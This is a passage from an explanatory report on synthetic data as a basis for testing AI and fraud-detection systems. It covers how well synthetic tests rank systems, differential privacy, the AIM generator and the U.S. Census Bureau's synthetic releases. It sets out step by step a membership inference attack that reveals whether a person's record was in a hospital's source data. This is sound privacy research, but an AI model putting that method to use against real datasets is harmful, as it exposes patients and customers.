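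Suppose real launderers split their payments in 70% of cases, but launderers in the synthetic data always do. A detector trained on the synthetic data would learn to look for split payments and would catch about 70% of real laundering, which may be as much as a detector trained on real data would catch. But the detector trained on synthetic data would score 100% on a synthetic test, and a better detector that also recognised other methods would score no higher.

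van Breugel and colleagues saw something similar with the prostate cancer data. They made several synthetic datasets, using simpler and more complex versions of CTGAN, and trained a model on each. All the models did about equally well on real patients, so "train on synthetic, test on real" would have rated the datasets as equally good. On synthetic patients, however, the models trained and tested on data from the more complex versions scored far higher.

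Synthetic data can look realistic and still be a poor guide to performance on real cases. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* describes a comparison of real and synthetic conversations from a treatment for trauma. The two sets had almost the same readability scores, 89.2 and 88.1, but differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress. A test based on the synthetic conversations could therefore give misleading results about these checks, which matter to clinics.

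To validate a test set, the supplier should run a range of finished detectors on both the synthetic and the real records and publish both sets of scores. This shows directly whether the detectors get similar scores and the same ranking on the real records. The method also works for simulated data, from bank transfers to mammograms, if somebody has real cases with reliable answers.

Such comparisons cover only what somebody thought to try, a weakness Kulynych and colleagues point out for statistical analyses. For logistic regression, the error has a mathematical limit based on how well simple tables of the synthetic data match those of the real data, but such limits are difficult to derive for more complex methods. A new kind of detector may depend on a pattern that the generator lost and that none of the supplier's detectors used. The supplier should include as many different kinds of detector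 as possible, and would have to repeat the comparison whenever detectors changed substantially.

A regulator that has real transactions could use them instead of synthetic data for the final decision. A validated synthetic test would still help at earlier stages, when hundreds of firms may each want to test dozens of versions. The regulator would need to compare synthetic and real results only occasionally.

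### Whether tests written by language models rank systems correctly

For systems that work with text, researchers can compare a test written by a language model with one written by people. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two tests put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write new multiple-choice questions about passages from twelve datasets that already included questions written by people. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.91, but the correlation between the scores themselves was lower, at 0.74. However, a language model had reworded most of the human-written questions to make sense without the passage, and had invented wrong answers to choose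 from, which probably made the two tests more alike. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.97 for its own question-writing system.

But a test can have a rank correlation above 0.9 and still misorder the best systems, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing among. If a test of ten systems swaps the best two and ranks the rest correctly, the correlation is 0.99. If it moves the best system down to fourth place and leaves the others in order, the correlation is still 0.93. The correlation stays high mostly because the test still separates good systems from bad ones.

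Averages can also hide disagreement on particular subjects. *YourBench* (2025) recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and its average scores ranked the models in the same order as the original. Across combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. Some of the disagreement may come from subjects becoming harder or easier, rather than from models changing rank within a subject. Still, a government test for tax advice or hospital records would cover one subject, so the perfect agreement on averages is weak evidence that such a test would rank models correctly.

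*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) provides better evidence, but only for one kind of work. SHELF is a collection of 62,899 documents, written by 25 language models, for testing software that sorts and finds library material. Bommarito ranked 24 systems by how well they identified a document's subject. The ranking on SHELF had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on human-written passages from old books, and 0.77 with the ranking on real catalogue records. Most such studies compare fewer systems, and small comparisons are unreliable. When Bommarito compared the rankings on two of SHELF's own tasks, the correlation was 0.45 for the first nine systems and 0.82 for all 24.

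The absolute scores did not carry over, and Bommarito warns against using them to estimate accuracy on a real catalogue. One reason is that the synthetic documents named their subject about three times as often as the human passages did, which made the task easier. Deleting these words and others from the documents' labels lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking.

Synthetic data ranks systems less reliably when they use different language models. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied systems that search a company's documents and pass the relevant ones to a language model, which writes an answer. For each of four document collections, it compared about 100 questions written by people with 100 written by GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the systems used the same language model but retrieved different amounts of text, and both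 sets of questions ranked them in mostly the same order. In the second, the systems used the same retrieval settings but different language models. The two rankings then differed substantially, and on some measures the order was partly reversed.

A developer adjusting its own product is in something like the first situation. Someone buying a chatbot is usually in the second, because competing products often contain different language models. A shared synthetic test might therefore help firms improve their systems but mislead buyers choosing between them. Each experiment covered only four or five systems, so the researchers did not test the results for statistical significance.

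The type of question may explain the disagreement with the more positive studies. Majurski and Matuszek's main results are for multiple-choice questions, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how the system words it. In the company study, systems wrote their own answers, and several of the measures compared the wording with a model answer. The synthetic questions were also more specific than real users' questions, which were often vague, and every system scored higher on the synthetic ones. Being good at working out what a confused user wants would do little to raise a language model's score on such questions.

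Scores on synthetic data can also predict real performance well for most systems but poorly for one. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested how well language models mark solutions to competition mathematics, using one set of solutions marked by experts and one synthetic set. The models' results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.89, but one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking, agreed with the correct marks much less on the synthetic set than on the expert-marked set. If a government used the synthetic set to choose a supplier, that model's developer could be unfairly disadvantaged despite the high correlation.

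### Whether they favour the author's relatives

Xu and colleagues found that language models had an advantage on translation tests that the models themselves had written, and this advantage may extend to products built on the same model or a related one. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that their synthetic questions favoured GPT-4o, which wrote them, but their experiment can't separate this effect from that of other differences between the questions.

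If a model gets the highest score on a test it wrote, the test may favour it, or the model may simply be the strongest. *Play Favorites* (2025) criticises some earlier research on models that act as judges for treating a model's high score for its own answers as proof of bias. Researchers could make the same mistake with models that write tests. To avoid it, they need an independent estimate of how good each model is, ideally from people.

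Bommarito had four language models sort the SHELF documents by subject and found that they were not consistently more accurate on documents written by their own family of models. One was about 5 points worse on those documents, one was about 3 points better, and the other two showed almost no difference. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, because a familiar style probably helps less in choosing one of 21 subjects than in translating a passage.

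A test written by a model may also be unfair to unrelated models. *Silencer* (2025) measured how models do on tests that they and others wrote, and found that some do worse than they should on model-written tests in general. Bommarito raises a related problem with search software, which tends to rank text written by language models above equivalent text by people. A test with only synthetic documents therefore can't show how a product would handle the mix of human and model-written text in a real archive.

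A public body could at least design its test to reveal favouritism. Part of SHELF contains documents that 15 language models from 11 companies wrote from the same set of instructions, and no model wrote more than about 9% of them. With a record of which model wrote each document, a tester can check whether a product does unusually well on one company's documents.

A public body could also add some questions from real users. Van Elburg and colleagues built one of their collections from queries that staff had put to an internal chatbot. An expert chose the sensible ones and corrected the answers, which left 94 questions. Most public bodies that run a helpline or chatbot could do the same. A sample of that size would reveal a badly misleading synthetic test, but a five-point gap between two products could easily be due to chance.

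## How privacy protection reduces fidelity

Disclosure risk rises with fidelity, so protecting the people in the source data makes a test less realistic. The conflict is greatest for unusual people. Jordon and colleagues give the example of a multi-billionaire in data about wealth. A synthetic version of the data will either get the statistics on the very rich wrong or reveal something about that person. Money launderers and patients with rare diseases are also unusual, and they are often the most important cases to include in a test.

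### How artificial records can expose real people

Synthetic data can reveal that a person's record was in the source data without containing a copy of it. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, fitted CTGAN to records from an American census dataset in which only one person came from the Netherlands. Somebody from the Netherlands appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the source data included that person, and in none when it didn't. The synthetic Dutch people were not the records most similar to the real one, but their presence showed that the real one was in the source data.

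That fact alone can be damaging if the source data comes from an HIV clinic or a list of suspected money launderers. An attempt to discover it is called a membership inference attack. Suppose an attacker already knows a woman's details and wants to find out whether her record was in a hospital's source data. The usual attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects similar real records, perhaps from another year, and obtains the program that the hospital used as its generator.
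2. The attacker draws many samples from these records and fits the generator to each sample twice, once with the woman's record added and once without it. This produces two piles of synthetic datasets.
3. The attacker reduces each dataset to a list of numbers, such as averages, frequencies and correlations between columns.
4. The attacker trains a classifier on these numbers to tell the two piles apart.
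5. The attacker runs the classifier on the dataset that the hospital published. The output is a guess about whether the woman was in the source data.

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tried this on Texas hospital records and American census records in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. From each dataset they chose five people at random and five outliers, such as patients with very high hospital charges. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is how often the attacker says "yes" about a person who is in the source data, minus how often the attacker says it about a person who isn't. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1.

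The attack hardly worked on people chosen at random. But for four of the five hospital outliers, the attacker's average advantage was above 0.2 with all three generators tested, and for one of them it was above 0.995 with CTGAN. For that patient, publishing the synthetic data was about as revealing as publishing the real records. Even a generator that copied each column separately left some people exposed, so low-fidelity data is not automatically safe. With this generator, the attacker's advantage against one outlier in the census records was more than 0.68.

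Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, reply that the experiment made the attack too easy. The source datasets had only about 1,000 records each, and those without the target contained no other patient with such high charges. The attacker only had to check whether the synthetic data included very high charges. When Sarmin and colleagues replaced the target with a different outlier, the attack often mistook that outlier for the target. A large hospital has many patients with very high charges, so each would be harder to detect.

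The same objection applies to the Dutch example, since a synthetic Dutch person proves only that some Dutch person was in the source data, but this gives little protection to the only Dutch person in town.

Sarmin and colleagues also criticise how Stadler and colleagues compared synthetic data with conventional anonymisation. The conventional method capped the top 5% of values, but the generators received the extreme values unchanged. When Sarmin and colleagues applied the same cap to both, synthetic data offered the better combination of privacy and usefulness. The criticism is fair, but capped data might not be suitable for a fraud test, because the largest transfers would look like moderately large ones.

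### Checks that miss leaks

Instead of running such attacks, many makers of synthetic data measure how close the synthetic records are to the real ones, usually with a check called distance to closest record. The maker sets aside some real records and builds the generator from the rest, which are the source records. For each source record, the maker then finds the nearest synthetic record and the nearest set-aside record. In the version that *ReMIA* (2026) describes, the synthetic data fails if the synthetic record is the nearer one for significantly more than half of the source records. The idea is that synthetic records should be no more similar to the source records than other people's real records are.

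Yao and colleagues tested a stricter version, which combined this check with two similar ones. They used three generators on three datasets, and in seven of the nine combinations every synthetic dataset passed. Membership inference still worked on many of the unusual people they targeted. For one combination in which every dataset had passed, they attacked all 1,000 people in the source data. They scored each attack by the probability that it ranks a dataset made with the person's data as more likely to have used that data than one made without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The probability was at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200.

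Distance is a poor guide to privacy partly because it combines all the columns. Country of birth is one of 15 columns in the census data, so a synthetic person who shares only that column with the Dutch person counts as distant. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) adds that the check averages over records, although every individual has to be protected. The check can also raise false alarms where real records are naturally close together.

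Commercial synthetic data tools often test privacy by measuring how similar the synthetic records are to real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, looked at twelve companies that sell such tools and found that five did not offer differential privacy. They also constructed a synthetic dataset that reproduced every outlier in the source data and still passed the usual similarity checks. Some tools delete synthetic records that are too close to real ones, but this can leave visible gaps around the real records.

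Ganev and De Cristofaro also found that the privacy check can leak information. An attacker who can repeatedly generate datasets and see the privacy scores for each can work out where the real records are. Their attack recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers. It would not work against a regulator that published one file and kept the scores and the generator private. A service that produced new test data on demand, with a privacy score for each dataset, would be much more exposed to this attack.

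Membership inference is a better check, but passing it doesn't prove the data is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* considers existing attacks on synthetic data either unrealistic or too weak to distinguish safer generators from riskier ones. The attacks also take so much computation that a supplier can usually test only the people who seem most at risk. Yao and colleagues fitted 1,000 generators to prepare the attack on each person. When they attacked everyone in one dataset, they found that their method of choosing likely victims had missed many vulnerable people.

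### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the generator can reveal, whatever attack someone invents later. The limit applies to the procedure that makes the data, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished dataset. Suppose D and D′ are two source datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is the procedure, and S is any set of possible outputs, such as all synthetic datasets that include a Dutch person. The procedure satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

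Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which *AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) sets at one in a billion. If we ignore δ, adding or removing a person's record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. The Dutch example breaks this rule for any ε, because a result that had a 92% probability with the person's record had zero probability without it.

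The formula also limits what an attacker can conclude. The last column of the table is for an attacker who starts out thinking a person is equally likely to be in or out of the source data.

| ε | Largest change in the probability of any result | Greatest certainty the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |

At ε = 10 the guarantee by itself provides almost no protection, although actual attacks usually achieve much less than the formula allows. Stadler and colleagues measured an attacker's advantage of 0.23 against one outlier in hospital data at ε = 10, and 0.03 at ε = 1. A supplier that chooses a large ε is relying partly on nobody finding a much better attack.

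Even when ε is small, people can still learn things about a person that would be just as clear without that person's record. If the data shows that smokers often get lung cancer, an insurer can apply this to a smoker who was never in the data. The value of ε also does not measure accuracy, since a file of random numbers satisfies the formula perfectly.

Budgets for separate releases add up. If a health agency fits a generator to the same patients every year with ε = 1, the total after five years is ε = 5. Drawing more records from a generator that already satisfies the formula does not increase the total, so a supplier can produce new test sets from one generator as often as it likes, although they will all share the generator's mistakes.

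A guarantee also depends on the program working as intended. Stadler and colleagues tested two generators, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, at ε = 0.1, which should have kept the attacker's advantage below about 0.11, but it was above 0.9 for two of the five hospital outliers. The programs had read each column's highest and lowest values directly from the source data, which revealed anyone with an extreme value. After the researchers set the ranges independently of that data, most outliers had the promised protection. Sarmin and colleagues attribute the original failure to the unusual difference between the datasets with and without an outlier. That explanation is unconvincing because the formula covers any two datasets that differ by one record, however extreme.

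The repair made the data much less accurate. The real average charge for accommodation was around $10,000. With independent ranges, the average in the PrivBayes data was off by $621,000 even at ε = 10, compared with $34,000 when the program read the exact ranges. This is probably because the program sorted charges into 25 bands, which become very wide if they must cover any possible bill.

Stadler and colleagues also measured how well a model could predict patients' risk of death after training on each kind of data. With 1,000 source records, the model was right 72.2% of the time after training on real data, 68.0% with synthetic data from an ordinary generator, and 62.0% with synthetic data from PrivBayes at ε = 10. With 5,000 source records, the two synthetic datasets gave 68.9% and 68.4%. Differential privacy therefore lowered accuracy by six percentage points with the smaller source and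 half a point with the larger one. These results are for training rather than testing, but they suggest that the same protection reduces fidelity less when the source dataset is large.

### How AIM makes synthetic data

Most successful methods for differentially private tables work by adding noise to counts. AIM, which the FCA used for its money-laundering data, is a well-known example. The user first lists the tables of counts that the synthetic data should reproduce. One might show how many customers there are for each combination of age group, region and account type. AIM then proceeds as follows:

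1. It counts the values in each column separately, adds noise to the counts, and builds a first model in which the columns are unrelated.
2. It chooses a table that the current model fits badly. It prefers tables that overlap with many of those on the user's list, and avoids tables with so many cells that the noise would outweigh the improvement. The choice is partly random, because it depends on the real records and could otherwise leak information about them.
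3. It counts the real records in each cell of that table and adds noise to every count.
4. It fits a new model to all the noisy tables it has measured so far.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has spent the privacy budget. If a round changes the model very little, the next round gets a larger share of the budget and therefore less noise.
6. It draws synthetic records from the final model.

The method uses about 10% of its privacy budget to choose tables and the other 90% to measure them. In experiments on six datasets, McKenna and colleagues found that the next best method's errors were about 1.6 times as large on average.

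AIM requires a limited number of possible values in each column, so it has to sort exact amounts of money into bands first. Too few bands would hide a launderer who keeps payments just below a reporting threshold, and too many would leave very few records in each. McKenna and colleagues describe the general problem as "far from solved".

### What happens to small counts

A simpler method than AIM shows why rare cases are reproduced less accurately. Suppose a regulator wants 100 tables of counts and divides a privacy budget of ε = 1 equally among them, so each table gets 0.01. Adding or removing one record changes one cell in each table by 1, so the regulator can protect a table by adding random noise to each cell from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. The standard deviation of this noise, the usual measure of a typical error, is √2 times the scale, or about 141 per cell.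 With a total budget of ε = 10, it is about 14.

| Real count in the cell | Typical error at ε = 1 | Typical error at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 1,180% | 118% |

The noise barely changes a cell of 50,000, but a cell of 12 could easily come out as 150, or as a negative number that the generator has to treat as roughly zero. Even at ε = 10, the typical error is larger than the smaller cell's count.

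AIM uses its budget more efficiently by measuring only the tables that improve the model most. It also uses Gaussian noise, which would be roughly half as large in this example. Because tables with many columns have small counts, AIM often measures a simpler table instead. This makes the data as a whole more accurate, but AIM may never measure the combination that distinguishes a rare kind of case. When Raab divided an ε of 1, or even 10, equally among the 55 tables in her Edinburgh census example, the added noise left the data of very little use.

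Suppose that 12 of a hospital's patients have a rare disease, and nine of them have an unusual blood result that a good diagnostic system would use. The synthetic data might contain no patients with the disease, or more than a hundred, and their blood results would be largely random. A system that had learned the real link between the disease and the blood result would score badly on these patients. Its overall score could still look normal, because nearly all the other patients have common conditions. Generating more synthetic patients with the disease would not help, because they would follow the same wrong pattern. Separate scores for a small ethnic minority or an unusual method of fraud would be unreliable for the same reason.

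Stadler and colleagues tested whether adding an outlier to the source data helped a model make correct predictions for a similar patient. In one case, adding the outlier raised the probability of a correct prediction by 19 percentage points when they trained the model on real data, but by only 2 points when they trained it on synthetic data from PrivBayes at ε = 1. They conclude that synthetic data with formal privacy guarantees does not preserve the detail needed to study outliers in financial fraud or medicine.

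Sarmin and colleagues disagree, citing a study in which detectors trained on synthetic credit-card data did about as well as those trained on real data in some situations. Those detectors learn what normal records look like and flag anything that doesn't fit, so they don't need realistic fraud in their training data. But a test needs realistic fraud to measure how much fraud a detector catches.

More source data reduces the relative error, because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of records. If 100 banks each have 12 cases of one type of money laundering, a regulator that pools their records has 1,200 cases, and noise of 141 is an error of 12%. A public body with the power to collect records from many institutions therefore has an advantage over a single bank that makes its own synthetic data.

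Bank data is also harder to protect because the basic formula covers one record, which is one person in a census but one payment in a file of transactions. To give the same protection to a customer who made 200 payments, the regulator would need to add up to 200 times as much noise or use only a few payments from each customer. Using only a few payments would remove the long sequences that reveal some money laundering. Users should therefore ask whether a supplier's ε applies to a person or a payment.

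A supplier can at least warn users which patterns are unreliable. AIM can calculate an upper limit on the error in each table on the user's list without using more of the privacy budget. In one experiment, the limit was typically about four times the actual error for tables that AIM had measured and eight times for the others. But these limits apply to counts, and a user can't easily convert them into a limit on the error in a detector's score.

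No generator can fully avoid the conflict between privacy and fidelity. Kulynych and colleagues explain that if a dataset gives accurate enough answers to about as many simple questions as there are people in it, an attacker can combine the answers to reconstruct most people's secrets. Differential privacy lets the supplier choose how much accuracy to give up, but doesn't remove this limit. A test for one task needs fewer accurate answers than a general-purpose dataset, so the supplier can make those answers more accurate at the same level of privacy.

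Kulynych and colleagues object that a data owner who knows exactly which results users want could just publish those results. A supplier of test data can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance what developers' systems will look for.

### Other ways to protect people

Raab proposes coarsened tables as a middle way, and these distort small counts less. Statistical offices often hide any count below 10, but someone can sometimes recover a hidden count by subtracting one published table from another. Raab's method is meant to prevent this by altering every count. It rounds each count up to a multiple of ten, then subtracts five so that the totals stay roughly right. A count of 12 becomes 20 and then 15. This preserves the small group much better than adding noise with a standard deviation of 141, or even 14.

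The method distorts the smallest groups. In the Edinburgh census, one employer lived on independent means and no employer was unemployed, but both counts became five. The data owner can keep a zero for impossible combinations, such as a child with a driving licence, but has to identify them first. Patterns that involve three characteristics can also disappear if the owner uses only tables of two. The synthetic records did not fully reproduce how age varied with marital status among women who headed households in Raab's data. Tables of three characteristics would capture more of this pattern, but they contain smaller counts.

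Coarsening also has no guarantee like that of differential privacy. Raab asks whether a powerful program could work backwards from many overlapping tables to the original counts, but doesn't answer the question. A data owner should run membership inference attacks on data produced this way before publishing it. The method is probably best suited to data with few variables, since Raab's eleven produced more than 50 million possible combinations, close to the limit of her laptop's memory.

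In a simulation built without source records, rare cases pose no more privacy risk than common ones. Modellers can therefore include 1,000 examples of an unusual kind of money laundering, if the experts know enough about it. If they adjust the simulation to match real customers, they must check that the statistics they use don't expose anyone.

A supplier could also add simulated criminals to ordinary records generated from protected counts. That would use the privacy budget for common behaviour, where noise does least harm, but a detector might spot the criminals just because a different program generated their records.

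Finally, a supplier can keep more fidelity by restricting access. Users of the Scottish Longitudinal Study, for example, can request synthetic extracts after agreeing to a licence, and a Dutch education agency has a similar arrangement. A contract limits the number of possible attackers and lets the supplier punish anyone who tries an attack, although it doesn't reduce the information in the data. This approach is less suitable for a test meant for everyone, because the supplier may struggle to detect an attack that someone runs on a private computer.

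### When the law treats synthetic data as anonymous

Data protection authorities in the UK and the EU don't treat data as anonymous just because it is synthetic. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in its own version, data is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. Those means include combining the data with other information, and how likely they are to be used depends on the cost and time required and the technology available. The GDPR doesn't restrict the use of anonymous data.

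In a 2014 opinion, the EU's national authorities named three risks: someone might single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. Stadler and colleagues base their attacks on this opinion. A synthetic file with no names or copied records can still allow linking and inference, as the hospital outliers show.

Making synthetic data and publishing it raise separate legal questions. According to the UK Information Commissioner's guidance, which Raab quotes, realistic synthetic data generally requires some real data, and any processing of real data about identifiable people must comply with the law. A hospital therefore needs a lawful basis for fitting a generator to patients' records even if the result is anonymous. GDPR does not apply if no personal data goes into the generator, as with a simulation built only from expert rules or a low-fidelity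 file based on a public description of the columns.

No fixed value of ε or score on a distance check can establish that synthetic data fitted to real people's records is legally anonymous. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that almost all the companies they examined claimed to comply with privacy laws, although there is no established standard for judging legal compliance from a technical measure of privacy. Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who claims that data is legally anonymous should test it with membership inference attacks rather than distance checks.

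The legal test for anonymity depends on what recipients are likely to do, so the same file might count as anonymous in a secure facility but not on a public website. A publicly released test dataset therefore needs the strongest protection and will usually represent rare cases least accurately. Some public bodies have accepted this loss of accuracy. Israel's health ministry, for example, released a differentially private version of its birth registry.

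## What census agencies learned from releasing synthetic records

Statistical offices have released synthetic records for about twenty years, mainly to economists and other social scientists. The U.S. Census Bureau has rerun some users' analyses on the confidential records, which shows how often synthetic and confidential records produce the same results.

### The proposals of 1993

In 1993 the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little proposed that agencies release simulated records in place of confidential ones. Rubin wanted to simulate every answer. Little proposed keeping the real respondents and replacing only some of their values, such as very high incomes. Both adapted multiple imputation, a method that uses a statistical model to fill in each missing survey answer several times. The differences between the filled-in values show how uncertain they are.

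*Multiple Imputation for Disclosure Limitation* (Reiter, 2009) illustrates Rubin's version with a survey of 10,000 people that records race, sex, income and disease status. The agency also has a list of the whole population that gives everyone's race and sex. It picks 20,000 people at random from the list and uses a model fitted to the survey to invent an income and a disease status for each. It does this ten times with different people and publishes all ten files. An analyst runs the same analysis on each file and averages the results.

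With only one file, the analyst would treat invented values as if somebody had observed them, and would be too confident in the result. Several files reveal the extra uncertainty, because the results vary from file to file. For Little's version, the formula is:

variance of the averaged result = average variance within a file + (variance between files ÷ number of files)

The variance is the square of the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an estimate. Suppose four files give average incomes of $40,000, $41,000, $43,000 and $44,000, each with a standard error of $1,000. The combined estimate is $42,000, and the formula gives a standard error of about $1,350. Rubin's version requires a different formula based on the same idea.

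However, the formulas can't detect a mistake that all the files share. If the model ignores a link between income and the disease, none of the files will contain that link. Reiter therefore wanted agencies to publish the models they used, or at least describe which relationships the models included.

### Survey answers linked to earnings records

The best-studied release is the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) asks American households about their jobs, income and benefits. The Census Bureau linked the answers to tax records of earnings and to social security records of retirement and disability benefits. The linked records would be valuable to researchers but too revealing to publish, so the Bureau released a synthetic version in 2007. That version replaced all but four of more than 600 variables with synthetic values. The current version, from 2018,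 replaces every variable and covers about 783,000 people from nine rounds of the survey that began between 1984 and 2008.

The generator works through the variables one at a time. For each one, it uses the real data to fit a model that predicts the variable from those already processed. It then draws a value for each synthetic person, based on the synthetic values that person already has. The Bureau modelled each year's earnings separately, with the previous year's earnings as a predictor. It repeated the whole process to produce four files.

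Researchers originally used the data on a server at Cornell University. They could also ask the Bureau to check their results through a procedure called validation:

1. The researcher writes a program and runs it on the synthetic data until it works without errors.
2. Census staff copy the program to a secure computer and run it on the confidential records.
3. Staff check that the output doesn't reveal anything about an individual.
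4. The researcher receives the approved results, but never sees the records.

Researchers have used the data to study earnings gaps, disability insurance, the minimum wage and many other subjects. Vilhuber (2024), who helped to run the server, recalls in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* that more than 100 people got access in its first five years, but far fewer published anything. Vilhuber adds that almost none of the published articles relied on the synthetic results. Researchers used the synthetic data to prepare their analyses and the confidential data for their findings.

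Their caution was justified. Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, ran a wide range of analyses on both the synthetic and the confidential data. Both of them work at the Census Bureau and used to help with validation. For simple statistics such as averages and medians, the typical (median) difference between the two results was 8%. For regressions, which estimate how one variable depends on others, it was 24%, or 12% without one study of disability insurance. They also checked whether 94 regression estimates led to the same conclusion:

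| Outcome on the synthetic data | Share of estimates |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as on the confidential data | 63% |
| Missed a relationship that the confidential data shows | 33% |
| Found a relationship that the confidential data doesn't show | 2% |
| Found a relationship in the opposite direction | 2% |

Nearly all the mistakes were missed relationships, because synthesis tends to weaken the links between variables. In a test for AI systems, weakened links would lower the score of a detector that relies on them but not the score of a cruder one, so the test could understate the difference between the two.

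The failures were also fairly predictable. Analyses that followed a person's earnings over time did badly, probably because the Bureau had modelled the level of earnings in each year rather than the change between years. Analyses that added information from outside the file did worst, and their synthetic results had almost no connection to the confidential ones. A detector that looks up a bank's customers in a company register would have a similar problem, since synthetic customers have no genuine entries there.

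Vilhuber and Abowd (2015), in *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*, describe a case in which synthetic data could have misled researchers. Marianne Bertrand and two colleagues were studying how much of a couple's income the wife earns. In several datasets, the number of couples dropped sharply at the point where the wife starts to earn more than her husband, but the synthetic data showed no drop. The researchers asked for their analysis to be checked against the confidential records, and the drop appeared there. The Census Bureau could then use this result to improve its models. Bertrand's team was suspicious of the synthetic data because they had seen the drop in other datasets. A researcher who had only the synthetic file might have concluded that there was no drop.

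### Records of American businesses

Business records are harder to protect than household records because a few very large companies stand out and the public already knows a lot about them. For this reason, statistical offices rarely publish records of individual firms. In 2011 the U.S. Census Bureau released the *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database*, with 21 million records covering workplaces in every sector from 1976 to 2000. The Bureau synthesised each workplace's employment, payroll, opening and closing years, and whether it belonged to a larger company. It left out locations and details of the parent firm.

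Those omissions made the data unsuitable for many of the people who wanted it. By August 2015 the Bureau had received 100 applications and refused 21 because the data couldn't support the project. Eleven of the refused applicants wanted to compare places and six needed information about firms. Others probably read the documentation and never applied. A supplier of test data would face the same problem if it left out columns that developers' systems used.

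Validation was available on the same server, but only five of the 79 approved projects had requested it by then. Some of the others may have been unfinished or abandoned. In 60% of the requests, researchers asked for more results than the Bureau's privacy rules allowed.

For a few validated projects, Vilhuber compares the synthetic and confidential results using confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true value. The overlap measure divides the length the two intervals share by the length of each, then averages the two fractions, so identical intervals score 1. If the confidential interval runs from 2 to 6 and the synthetic one from 4 to 12, they share a length of 2. That is half of the first interval and a quarter of the second, so the overlap is 0.375.

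For the business data, the average overlap was 0.87 in one project, 0.22 in another, and 0.16 and 0.10 in two requests from a third researcher. In the request that averaged 0.10, at least three-quarters of the estimates had no overlap. Two projects that used the SIPP data had overlaps of 0.49 and 0.39. These are only six requests, but they show that a dataset can be accurate for one user and nearly useless for another. Similarly, an average accuracy figure for a synthetic test would give a developer little assurance about any one system.

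Vilhuber and Abowd wanted to run the same analyses on cruder synthetic data, in which each variable was generated separately, but had no results yet. That comparison would have shown how much the Bureau gained by modelling relationships between variables. A supplier of AI tests should make the same comparison, because a high-fidelity test isn't worth the extra privacy risk if it predicts real performance no better than a low-fidelity one.

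### Why the server closed

Cornell shut down the public server on 30 September 2022, when it had about 300 registered users. Vilhuber doesn't give a specific reason, but the server had always been a pilot project and wasn't designed to grow. It depended on research grants and, in its last years, on funds attached to one professor's post at Cornell.

Validation also took a lot of work. Census staff read and ran each program by hand, then reviewed the output. Programs that had worked at Cornell often failed at the Bureau because files were missing or the software versions differed. Some researchers had typed intermediate results from the synthetic data into their programs, so the programs couldn't recalculate them from the confidential data. Researchers initially got results within a few weeks, but they waited much longer after the Bureau introduced new privacy procedures.

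The SIPP Synthetic Beta remained available after the closure. In July 2024 the Bureau began letting approved researchers download the files and use them on their own computers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, last revised in July 2025, staff still validate results free of charge, as resources permit. Simple requests can take as little as seven working days. Programs must be written in one of two statistical packages, SAS or Stata. The Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish results it hasn't validated. The data is ageing, since its earnings records end in 2014.

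The Bureau still calls the business database experimental and is researching a version that would add differential privacy, more recent years and perhaps locations. It no longer advertises a way to obtain the existing data or validate results, so new users probably can't count on doing either.

Vilhuber proposes making validation cheaper with containers, which package a program with all the software it needs. The agency would publish a standard container with the synthetic data, and the researcher would develop the analysis inside it. A computer could check that the program runs before agency staff looked at it. This would prevent most of the failures at Cornell, but staff would still have to review the output for privacy. Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, think recent AI could help automate some of this work.

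### The dispute over the American Community Survey

The Census Bureau also considered synthetic data for the American Community Survey, a far more widely used product. The survey goes to millions of households each year, and researchers rely on its public file of individual answers. In 2009 Reiter reported that a synthetic version of the full survey was in development. In 2021 the Bureau said it hoped eventually to replace the public file with a fully synthetic one.

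Its reason was that the usual protections, such as rounding values or swapping them between households, no longer seemed strong enough. Stanley and Totty explain that attackers now have better computers and statistical methods, and much more public data to match against the survey.

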